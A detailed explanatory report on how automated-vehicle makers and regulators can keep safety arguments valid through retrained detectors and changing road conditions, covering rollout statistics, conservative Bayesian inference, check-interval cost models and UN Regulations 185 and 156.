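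A case-by-case comparison of the old and new versions can miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that both versions classify correctly, but that only the old version still gets right after someone slightly alters them. A manufacturer could test both versions of the cone detector on each picture after adding blur and noise and changing the lighting.

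A rule that forbids all new errors would block almost every update, including ones that prevent many more accidents than they cause. Ranking new errors by their possible harm is more sensible. The manufacturer could accept a version that confuses two kinds of lane-closure marker in 150 cases, but reject one that overlooks a worker in a situation the old version handled. Someone therefore has to look at each of the 150 cases.

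The same test cases also become less useful with repeated use. If developers train 20 equally good candidates and release the one with the best score on 10,000 cases, its score may be up to about 0.4 percentage points too high by luck alone, which is a large part of an apparent one-point gain. The manufacturer can correct for this by retesting the chosen version on cases that nobody used to choose it.

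### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reusable outline, called the continuous-evolution pattern, for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The argument rests on a controlled process for updating the system and rolling it back, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within limits set beforehand, and a record of who approved the release. Each piece of evidence needs a date and a link to the earlier version.

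The comparison requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is a weak condition if the test is small. Suppose the old version missed 2% of closures at night and the new one misses 4%. In a test with 100 such closures, the old version would miss about two and the new one about four. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the update would probably pass. A better rule would set a limit in advance on how much worse the new version may be, and require enough test cases to rule out a larger decline. Lee and colleagues set such a limit in their own case study, where an AI system replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts.

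Tests before release can follow the stages of the V-model by Ullrich and colleagues. Engineers test the new version on simulated data, then on recorded real-world data, and then in shadow mode. After these stages, it controls a car, first on a closed track and later in a field trial on public roads. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but failures also have more serious consequences.

The release to the fleet can likewise start with a few cars. If they have no failures, the distance they have driven can be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate after n kilometres without a failure is about 3/n.

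Twenty cars driving 200 kilometres a day cover 120,000 kilometres in 30 days. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 40,000 kilometres. If the manufacturer then moves to 200 cars, they will cover 1.2 million kilometres in the next 30 days, and a version that fails at the limit would average 30 failures. In general, if the next stage is k times as long as all the driving so far, the trial evidence alone cannot rule out an average of 3k failures in it. If each stage only doubles the total distance, that average is three, but it takes eight doublings to get from 120,000 to 30 million kilometres.

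These are upper limits, and a version that has passed thorough tests should do much better. Even so, a small trial mainly protects against gross errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which the fleet grows in steps as a cautious estimate of its chance of driving the next stretch without a failure improves. The first cars must also meet the conditions that matter, because a trial of twenty cars that never pass a night closure provides no evidence about night closures, however far the cars drive.

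To be able to reverse an update quickly, the operator keeps the old version, along with its maps, settings and safety case. But the old version may no longer be safe where conditions have changed. If the manufacturer withdraws the new roadworks detector, it must also restore the ban on stretches with panels, because the old detector still cannot recognise them. Reversing an update also removes every other correction in it, so small updates are easier to reverse than large ones.

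Some operators cannot return to an earlier version of their system. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. Such an operator needs a contract that fixes the model version, or must test for changes itself. Lee and colleagues also warn that continuously updated safety cases can overwhelm people with evidence, and that common standards and reliable tools for managing it are still lacking.

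### Starting the count again

By the same formula, demonstrating a rate of at most one failure per 10 million kilometres requires 30 million kilometres without a failure. A single failure raises the distance to about 47 million. If no evidence carries over from the old version, the count starts again with every update. A fleet of 100 cars would then need more than four years of driving without a failure for each version. A fleet of 2,000 cars that receives a new version every six weeks drives 16.8 million kilometres between updates, so even without a failure it cannot demonstrate a rate lower than one per 5.6 million kilometres. Herd and colleagues also consider it impractical to demonstrate by distance alone that automated cars are safe from rare catastrophic failures.

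Frequent updates therefore conflict with statistical proof, although each update may make the cars safer. Manufacturers can partly resolve this by keeping the old recordings even when the old results no longer count. They can run the new detector on every closure the fleet has recorded. If it finds all of 600 representative closures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 0.5%. As with shadow mode, this works for testing detection but not whole manoeuvres.

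Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts earlier operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this wasteful, because a small change can reduce reliability drastically but rarely does. That argument is weaker for a retrained network, because Picardi and colleagues see no way to predict the effect of a small change. The old record still provides some evidence, since the new version has the same task and sensors and most of the same training data.

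*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that engineers can be too optimistic about a new version if they assume that what they believe about the old version's failure rate also applies to the new one, then update this belief with new tests. This can happen even when everyone is certain that the new version is at least as good, which makes the method look cautious.

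An invented example shows why. Engineers think it equally likely that the old detector misses one closure in 1,000 or one in 10. The update leaves a good detector as it was and improves a bad one to one miss in 100. The new version then recognises 100 closures in a row. If the engineers started from their beliefs about the old version, they would rule out the bad case almost completely and expect about 1.0 misses per 1,000 closures. They should instead start from equal odds of one miss in 1,000 and one in 100, which gives 3.6. The estimates differ because a detector that misses one closure in 100 passes such a test more than a third of the time, while one that misses one in 10 almost never does.

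### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, chosen before the test. Engineers seldom have good reasons for a complete distribution, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that writing one down anyway can add assumptions that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed over several papers, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". They then report the result from the least favourable of all the priors that fit those beliefs.

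For a claim that the rate is at most p, after n kilometres without a failure, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. It puts all the confidence, θ, exactly at ε, because failure-free driving supports that rate less than any lower one. It puts all the doubt just above p, because a rate far above p would probably have caused a failure already. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

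Let p be one failure per 10 million kilometres and ε one per 100 million. The table shows how far the cars must drive without a failure before the confidence in p reaches 95%.

| Confidence in ε before driving | Failure-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million km |
| 80% | 17 million km |
| 90% | 8 million km |

Engineers who are already 90% confident can save nearly three quarters of the 30 million kilometres. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* cautions that the classical and Bayesian 95% figures mean different things. In the classical calculation, a car that failed more often than the target would have shown a failure in at least 95% of such trials. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the car meets the target, given the engineers' stated beliefs. The saving comes entirely from those beliefs, so a team that asserts 90% without good evidence has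 assumed most of what it wanted to prove.

The old version's record can help to justify such a belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests conservative Bayesian inference as a source of confidence in a new software version. Littlewood and colleagues add a second failure rate to the method and connect it to the first through one belief, that with probability c the new version fails no more often than the old one. This belief sets no limit on how often the new version fails otherwise. If the old version fails on one closure in 10,000 and c is 90%, the expected failure rate of the new version, before any tests, could be as high as 10%, because in the remaining 10% of cases it might fail every time. A short series of tests quickly rules out such extreme cases, so the argument needs both the old version's record and tests of the new one.

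### Reasons to believe that a new version is no worse

With this method, the argument depends on confidence that nothing has become worse. Salako and colleagues discuss several ways to support that confidence. If engineers repair known faults and leave the rest of a program alone, the new version will usually be better, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The history of similar repairs therefore limits how confident a manufacturer can be. If three of its last 20 updates made something important worse, it can hardly claim more than 85% confidence that the next one won't.

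Retraining justifies less of this confidence than an ordinary repair does, because it also changes the rest of the program. In the comparison above, 150 of the 400 cases that changed got worse. A low negative flip rate on safety-critical cases would be useful evidence, as would a record of low rates in previous releases.

Engineers can make a much stronger argument if they add a safeguard without removing anything. Salako and colleagues give the example of a second, independent monitor that can also trigger the safe action, so that the system fails only where the old one would have failed too. A manufacturer could similarly run the old and new detectors side by side and have the car leave the lane if either reports a closure. In the 10,000-case comparison, both versions are wrong in the same 250 cases. If all the errors were missed closures, the pair would miss 250, while the new version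 alone would miss 400. However, the pair needs more computing and produces all the false alarms of both detectors. The argument would fail if the second network slowed the computer so much that the car reacted too late.

In the most recent worked example, the operating conditions change while the model stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now continues into spring and summer. For each season, they are 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios.

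The reported minimum confidence after 200 failure-free summer scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. The 1,000 old winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 new summer ones, so each old scenario counts for about an eighth of a new one.

Those confidence figures seem too high, because some beliefs that meet all the stated conditions give lower figures. For instance, an engineer could hold the beliefs in this table.

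| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Never | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, Bayes' theorem gives this engineer a confidence of 84.7%, which the guaranteed minimum cannot exceed. Without any winter scenarios, the minimum is 82.7%. The winter record therefore adds at most two percentage points to the guarantee, instead of more than five. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to later work, so their exchange rate of eight to one cannot be used to judge how much earlier evidence still counts for a retrained detector.

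Most of these calculations assume that failures are independent, but cars that meet the same roadworks on the same day can fail for the same reason. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that conservative bounds are possible without this assumption. A more basic requirement is a complete record of failures. If a car enters a closed lane smoothly and no trigger saves the event, the manufacturer counts those kilometres as failure-free and carries the miscount over to the next version.

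The old kilometres must also have been driven in conditions similar to the new ones. If a fleet drove 30 million kilometres before the first panel appeared, those kilometres provide a good deal of evidence about how it handles cones, rain and night driving, but none about how it handles panels. The manufacturer has to collect that evidence from scratch.

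## How often to check, and what checking costs

The manufacturer can't start collecting evidence about panels until someone has noticed them, so the timing of its checks determines how long the cars drive with an outdated detector. Ullrich and colleagues do not specify how often to check. An operator can run an admissibility check on fixed dates, after certain events, or continuously, and each timing misses changes that another would catch.

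### Fixed dates, events and continuous monitoring

An event-based check starts when something happens that could undermine the safety case, such as a new law, a software update, a wider operational design domain (ODD) or an alarm. It works well for changes that someone announces. If the road authority publishes a notice about the new panels and the manufacturer reads it, the check can happen before any crew uses one. But nobody announces it when crews start putting out fewer cones, so that change would not start a check.

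Continuous monitoring detects changes in whatever the cars measure, from sudden fog to a rising rate of near misses. It cannot detect changes that leave those measurements the same, such as a new meaning for orange markers or a drop in the public's tolerance for a familiar risk.

Scheduled checks are usually the slowest way to catch a change, but they don't depend on a notice or an alarm. Engineers can use them to label a fresh random sample, reread the assumptions in the safety case, compare the system with its competitors and test whether the monitors still work. Scheduled checks are therefore the main protection against slow changes and old gaps that have not triggered any other check.

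### An illustrative cost model

A simple model with invented figures shows how an operator could choose the interval. Harmful changes arise at a rate of λ a year, and each costs h a year until a check finds it. A check costs c. If the operator checks every T years, it makes 1/T checks a year, which cost c/T. A change is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average and costs hT/2. The total yearly cost is about

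c/T + λhT/2

As the interval grows, the checks cost less and the undetected changes cost more. The total is lowest when both cost the same, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a check costs €200,000, two harmful changes arise each year, and each such change costs €5 million a year. The best interval between checks is then √0.04 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The table shows the yearly cost of other intervals in millions of euros.

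| Interval | Checks | Undetected changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.4 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 month | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 weeks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 years | 0.1 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The operator does not need to find the best interval exactly, since doubling or halving it raises the total by only 25%. Rough estimates of λ and h are therefore enough. But even a rough estimate of λ is hard to get, because an operator's records contain only the changes it has found.

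The interval also depends on the size of the fleet. With ten times as many cars on the road, a change does about ten times as much harm, while a check of their shared software costs roughly the same. The best interval then falls to a little over three weeks. The model expresses injuries in euros, but a limit on risk still applies even if a longer interval would be cheaper.

### When the assumptions fail

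The formula assumes that every check finds every change. If a check finds a given change only half the time, and each check is independent of the last, a change lasts for 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval then shortens to six weeks, and the lowest possible cost rises from €2 million to about €3.5 million a year.

Checks that reuse the same test set are not independent. If the set contains only pictures of cones, every check will miss failures on panels, and checking more often will cost more without finding them. The operator should instead spend that money on new test pictures that include panels.

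The formula also assumes that repairs are immediate. If a repair takes six weeks, each change does harm for six weeks longer, which adds about €1.15 million a year in harm however often the operator checks. The operator can avoid most of this harm by restricting the cars as soon as it finds the change, but it then loses income, which the model doesn't include.

Many changes do little harm at first, as when crews replace their cones gradually. If the harm starts at zero and grows steadily to a rate of €5 million a year after twelve months, the best interval between checks is about twenty weeks instead of ten.

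Continuous monitoring adds a fixed yearly cost to the model. Suppose monitors catch three quarters of the harmful changes immediately. The scheduled checks then have to find only one change every two years, so the best interval between checks doubles to 0.4 years, and the combined yearly cost of checks and undetected changes falls from €2 million to €1 million. The monitors are worth buying if they cost less than the €1 million a year they save. But five false alarms a year would use up that saving if each led to a full check.

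### What delays a check in practice

Published evidence from automated driving is mostly about delays, not prices. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how to develop automated driving software both quickly and safely. DevSafeOps adds safety work to DevOps, a way of working in which developers release small updates often and use data from operation to plan the next ones. According to Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), which includes the review, the team screened 319 papers, included 62, and found 11 groups of obstacles and 26 proposed solutions.

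Several of the obstacles are delays. The review cites an estimate by Munk and Schweizer that updating a safety case for a bug fix can take up to two weeks. New features and a larger operational design domain (ODD) take longer. Assessors normally start when the other work is nearly complete, and outside certifiers can add delay. Even after a small software change, engineers have to analyse the whole vehicle, including its hardware, because safety depends on how the parts interact. They also do several kinds of safety analysis separately and by hand, so the results can contradict each other.

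One proposed remedy is to begin the safety case when development starts and have assessors review it in instalments. Another is to divide it into modules, with "contracts" that state what each part of the system guarantees to the others. If a change to one part leaves its contract intact, engineers don't have to reopen the rest of the argument. The modular approach helps less with a retrained detector, because only new tests can show whether the detector still meets its contract.

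Nouri and colleagues found no paper that questioned any of these obstacles or solutions. This lack of criticism is weak evidence that the solutions work, and the team calls for more research on how effective they are.

Some companies report much faster cycles. The robotaxi developer AutoX wrote that simulation and tests on vehicle hardware let it update its software within two days. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, says it compares its latest build with its current stable version every week. It is unclear whether either period includes renewing a safety case.

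### Why certificates for changing systems are unreliable

Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in 2022, most of them in Europe. They advise against giving every AI system the same fixed period of validity, such as three years. Traditionally, a certificate stays valid for its full term unless the system changes substantially, even if the world around the system changes. Their example is a model that once predicted perfectly how many bread rolls to bake and is probably wrong three years later. They recommend setting each system's period according to how quickly its inputs and surroundings change, and reassessing the system continuously or after particular triggers.

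When a model is retrained, assessors often cannot tell from the new data how it will change or whether the change is desirable. The interviewees said that assessors very often have to examine the entire system again after each round of learning. If the system learns while in use, the next round may begin before assessors finish this examination.

Rare cases may appear only after certification. One interviewee described a healthcare model that detected illnesses from measurements of people's steps. It did well in tests, but in use it could not interpret one person's movements. The developers first suspected a faulty measuring device, then discovered that the person had a rare illness. Repeating the original tests more often would not have revealed the problem, because the test data did not include the illness.

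According to the interviewees, continuous reassessment is very expensive, and the tools for it cost so much that some applications were no longer worthwhile. Those prices date from 2022 and may have fallen since. Many organisations avoided retraining because they feared unwanted changes. This spared them a new assessment, but the old model kept running while conditions changed. An expensive check can therefore make a system less safe if the operator has to pay for it before every repair.

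How much checking is worthwhile depends on the possible harm. Brecker and colleagues consider it reasonable to skip reassessment for a system that sorts tomatoes by colour, but not for one that controls factory robots near people or decides on loans. In the cost model, these systems differ in h. If the harm is 100 times smaller, the best interval between checks is ten times as long.

### Proposals for continuous vehicle approval

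Some companies want to make homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type, continuous. TÜV Rheinland describes how this could work in *Continuous Homologation for Software-defined Vehicles*, a white paper written with Bosch, T-Systems and others. The companies estimate that a new type has to meet 100 to 200 regulations, so they propose a database that finds the ones relevant to each planned change.

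A quick pre-check then determines how a change is approved. Changes that affect only software that is not critical to safety take a simple route, which ends with a confirmation before release. Changes to safety-critical parts take a complex route with full testing and documentation.

In one example, a car opens its doors automatically as a passenger approaches. The manufacturer later adds an app that lets a service technician open the parked car. The code that opens the door stays the same, so the companies assign the app to the simple route. But the update changes who may open the car, which could matter under the theft-protection regulations that the white paper cites.

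TÜV Rheinland and its partners claim that their process costs less, but they give no measured savings. Some of them sell testing services or software for this kind of work. Any savings would come mostly from comfort functions, since a retrained cone detector is critical to safety and would still take the complex route. The process begins with a request to change the vehicle, so it would not reveal that road crews have switched from cones to panels.

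### Tools that could make checks cheaper

Language models may shorten some of the work. Nouri built prototypes that draft hazard analyses, and others that write driving code, test it in a simulator and correct it. Experts who reviewed the hazard analyses found the tool useful but insisted that people check its output. Nouri considers current language models too immature to write the safety argument, because writing it is the last chance to notice missing evidence. The experiments used GPT-4 and smaller open models, so newer models may do better. A manufacturer would still need an independent review, whether a person or a model writes the argument.

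Simulation can replace some test driving. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, reports that its software made more than two million left turns in simulation before its first on a real road. But building realistic scenes takes a lot of work, so Nouri examined a method that reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions. Engineers can view it from positions where the car never was.

When the viewpoint moved 10 metres along the road, object detection in the reconstructed scene still had precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall above 80%. When it moved 3 metres sideways, some scores fell below 60%. Leaving a closed motorway lane moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways, so the method is weakest for the manoeuvre that matters most in the roadworks example.

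Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes a research project that combines several such tools, including ones for monitoring safety requirements in operation, testing updates on emulated vehicle hardware, and documenting those updates along the supply chain.

### Whether frequent updates add risk

Frequent checks can lead to frequent updates, and each update may introduce new faults. ELISA's *Safe Continuous Deployment* (2025), a set of slides from an industry project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, warns that the growing number of features, variants and configurations makes exhaustive testing across all vehicle models unmanageable. According to the slides, a car company also cannot roll back an update at scale, as a web company might, while someone is on the highway.

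Nouri and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, a modified version of an existing aircraft. They attribute the fatal crashes and worldwide grounding that followed to putting speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety work. But the MAX was one large modification rather than a series of frequent small ones, so it is better evidence for assessing each change carefully than for making fewer changes. Waymo's school bus failure supports the objection more directly, because Waymo traced it to a software release.

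The cost model can include this risk. Suppose the operator releases an update after every check, 15% of updates introduce a harmful fault, and the next check finds it. Shorter intervals lead to more faults, but each lasts for proportionally less time, so the faults cost 0.15 × €5 million = €750,000 a year at any interval.

Some faults do harm before any check can find them. If each faulty update causes another €1 million of damage on release, the average cost of each check and update rises by €150,000. The best interval then grows from ten weeks to about fourteen.

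This is a reason to update less often, but not to check less often, because a check that finds no problem doesn't require an update. Kodiak builds software every week but adopts a new build only if tests show a significant safety improvement.

### Who does the checking

Frequent checks also require enough qualified people. In an invented example, an authority oversees 50 systems, and each review takes an assessor 20 working days. Yearly reviews would take 1,000 days, or five full-time assessors each working 200 days a year. Reviews every ten weeks would take about 25 assessors. Brecker and colleagues stress how much skill this work demands. But only four of their interviewees were assessors, and the study did not measure how many assessors are available, so the evidence for a shortage is indirect.

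An authority could leave most checks to the operator and examine a random sample itself. The operator has an interest in finding nothing wrong, so the authority should choose the sample and have access to the original recordings. Brecker and colleagues also suggest sampling, along with automated assessment, to keep up with systems that learn continuously. Nouri and colleagues point out that software can do repetitive work such as confirming that the required evidence exists and measuring test coverage. Assessors would then have more time to judge whether the tests cover the right situations.

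However, assessors may come to trust whatever the software approves. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed described the same problem among people supervising an AI system that has usually been right. An authority could measure this by occasionally inserting a safety case with known errors and counting how many of the errors its assessors find.

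## Renewed approval of automated vehicles

Traffic law divides responsibility for checking ordinary cars among several parties. A manufacturer shows that a new type of car is safe enough to sell, an authority approves the type or investigates defects later, inspectors examine individual cars, and owners maintain them. Traditionally, none of them has checked whether software that drives thousands of cars still suits the roads. Lawmakers are now assigning that work mostly to the manufacturer, with an authority reviewing the results.

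Some permissions expire on a fixed date, and the holder must produce new evidence to renew them. Others last until an authority withdraws them, so the authority must first find out that something is wrong. Ullrich and colleagues want regular renewal, which resembles the first kind, but most vehicle approvals are of the second kind.

### Approval before sale or certification by the manufacturer

In countries that use type approval, including the EU's members and Japan, an authority examines each type of vehicle before it may be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator NHTSA can investigate once the vehicles are on the road. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the important evidence under type approval is therefore mostly in test records and files from before the sale, while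 under self-certification it is mostly in the reports that reach the regulator afterwards.

Type approval also involves some continuing control. Under the UN's 1958 Agreement on vehicle rules, an authority may grant an approval only if it is satisfied that the manufacturer can keep production in line with the approved type. This protects buyers against a factory that secretly switches to cheaper brakes. It does not help with the new roadworks panels, because a car that fails to detect them still matches its approved type exactly.

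### When the UN rules take effect

The World Forum adopted its two texts on automated driving on June 24, 2026. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the non-binding template, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it and covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

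Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it before then. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on July 30, 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object within six months, and it then enters into force at once. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

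### The audited safety management system

Both texts require a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which a company manages safety from development until the cars leave service. Sidley notes that the draft called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. These audits examine the company more than the car. In the roadworks example, an auditor could ask who reads the road authority's notices and what happens to a notice about a new marker. If nobody reads them, the auditor can discover this before the first new marker appears.

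The value of audits depends on how often they take place and how much the auditors know. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft template specified neither the frequency of audits nor clear qualifications for auditors. It was also unclear whether one country would accept another's audit. These points are still under discussion. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonising the audit provisions and adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would be particularly useful for learned systems, because cars with the same detector can fail together.

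### The safety case and its review

The manufacturer must show in its safety case that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. A type approval authority reviews this argument under Regulation 185, while a country can appoint another assessor under the template.

The assessor can order confirmatory tests rather than rely on the manufacturer's own, using the system description and the safety claims to choose scenarios. According to a guidance proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these tests may be virtual and may lie inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (ODD). An assessor who noticed that every closure in the file had cones could therefore ask for a test of one with panels, but would need to know that such panels exist.

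Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. This makes it easier to apply the same text to robotaxis, trucks and motorway functions, but leaves assessors with no official figure, such as one closed-lane entry per million kilometres, to compare with later results. A manufacturer can supply a figure by putting a measurable limit in its safety case. If the authority accepts that limit, a later breach of it is much easier to establish than a general claim of unreasonable risk.

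### What manufacturers must report, and how fast

In-service monitoring is the part of the rules closest to a repeated admissibility check. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft has three levels of reporting: manufacturers notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on wider trends. The working group made only minor amendments between January and the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes mostly to numbering and wording, along with fallback behaviour and data recording.

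The thresholds determine which events the authority learns about quickly. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft's tests for a reportable occurrence included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires towing. The alliance considers both too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and a light knock that disables a sensor might leave an automated car undrivable. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing order on crash reports.

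Reporting thresholds based only on injury and damage can also be too narrow for learned systems. A car can drive into a closed lane and out again without injuring anyone or needing a tow truck. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its closed-lane entries in 2026. Under such thresholds, an authority would learn of this pattern late, perhaps from a periodic report, and that report would also omit any entries that triggered no recording.

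*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes in-service monitoring as continuous safety validation, including after software updates. It calls for an early warning when a system responds differently from what the tests before approval predicted. Such a warning could have caught Waymo's school bus failure, which began with a new software release. It is less likely to catch the problem with the panels, because the detector responds to them the same way after approval as it would have before. Engineers would notice that problem only if they had defined the expected response as "leaves every closed lane" rather than "behaves as it did in the tests".

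Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), whether a relevant part failed, whether the car asked a person to take over, and whether someone assisted it remotely. It also asks for the distance driven with the system on, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. To judge safety at roadworks, an authority would also need to know how many closures the cars passed.

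### What an authority may do with a report

A report can lead to questions, an audit or new tests, and the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. Other countries have less control. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that finds that vehicles do not conform notifies the authority that approved them and may ban their sale and use on its territory until the problem is solved, but it does not repeat the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles, and the United Kingdom replied that it covered only the granting authority (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

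This division could delay a response to a local change. Suppose one country approves a car using tests with cones, and road crews in another switch to panels. The second country would see the problem first, but the approving country has the safety case and the power to change the approval. An industry proposal for Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, addresses a similar problem before approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records that the granting authority would inform and consult the receiving authorities at least 30 days in advance. The UN working party for automated vehicles approved the proposal with amendments in September. For a change after approval, the receiving authorities would also need to consult the granting authority.

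The authority must also decide when poor performance becomes an unreasonable risk. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance that would treat a shortfall as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared operational design domain supports that conclusion. This prevents a single unusual event from ending an approval. But in the first weeks after a change, the authority may know of one serious event and have too little data to estimate how often such events occur. A temporary restriction would then be better than waiting for more data.

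### Questions the working groups have left open

The drafters plan further work on the rules, including system updates and thresholds, the practical side of in-service monitoring, safety case requirements and mutual recognition. The working group has a mandate for three more years. A separate series of workshops on applying the rules began on October 15, 2026. A guidance document dated November 13 was submitted to the World Forum's session that month. It explains the requirements with examples but adds no obligations.

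According to a British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that no assessor has clear instructions to check.

Japan has raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Most of the methods described earlier assume that engineers can test a detector separately and connect its misses to a safety claim. With a single model, they may know only that the car entered the closed lane, not whether the model failed to detect the panels or detected them but steered into the lane anyway. So far, Japan has proposed a process for discussing the issue but no specific requirements.

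The European Commission has looked for possible safety performance indicators. Its researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Both measures need another road user or object to measure against, so neither would react to a car that enters an empty closed lane.

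### Software updates under Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 applies to software updates for all kinds of vehicles, automated or not. It requires a certificate for the manufacturer's update management system as well as an approval of the vehicle type. In the regulation's original version, the certificate lapses after at most three years unless it is renewed, which requires the authority to assess the system again. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not how well the car drives.

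The manufacturer first decides whether each update affects the approval. It needs a process for checking whether the update changes anything that defines an approved system, makes an entry in the approval documents incorrect, adds or enables a function that the car did not have at approval, or means that the old test results no longer cover the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer contacts the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval, ask for more tests, extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and can release the update. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarises guidance on how manufacturers can demonstrate this process through documents, presentations and audits.

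It is difficult to say whether earlier test results still apply to a retrained detector. On a strict reading, every retraining affects the approval, because the old results describe a model with different weights. On a looser reading, the results still cover the car as long as its function and limits stay the same. A manufacturer that releases a version every six weeks would make almost nine applications a year under the strict reading and perhaps none under the looser one. The working group still lists "system updates and thresholds" as an open item, which suggests that the new rules do not yet define which updates require an application.

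In October 2026 the Netherlands presented an idea that favours the looser reading. Manufacturers would have an audited AI management system covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, and would not need re-approval for model updates. Fixes would reach cars sooner, and authorities would not have to examine every version. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a detector that misses traffic cones at night that the previous version recognised. The authority could reduce this risk by agreeing on a set of safety-critical test cases in advance. An update would then avoid a new approval only if the manufacturer submitted its results on those cases and they stayed within set limits.

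Regulation 156 also uses identification numbers for software that matters to an approval. The number for each regulation changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can compare the number in the car with the approved one. Two retrained versions can share a number if the manufacturer judged that the second did not affect the approval. Investigators then need the manufacturer's detailed records to find out which weights were running during an accident. OICA, the international association of car makers, doubted the value of adding such numbers to every UN regulation and warned of circular references to Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). The UN working party nevertheless adopted further amendments on software identification in September 2026.

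The rules for the management system have also changed. A 2025 amendment requires certificates to state which version of the regulation they apply to, because companies may have to adapt their systems to the newer requirements (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025)). Readers can then tell whether a valid certificate is based on an old requirement. A safety case also needs to state which version of the requirements it applies to, so that readers can check this.

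Regulation 156 requires an assessment only when a manufacturer updates its software, so it requires none if road crews switch to a different kind of cone and the manufacturer doesn't change its detector.

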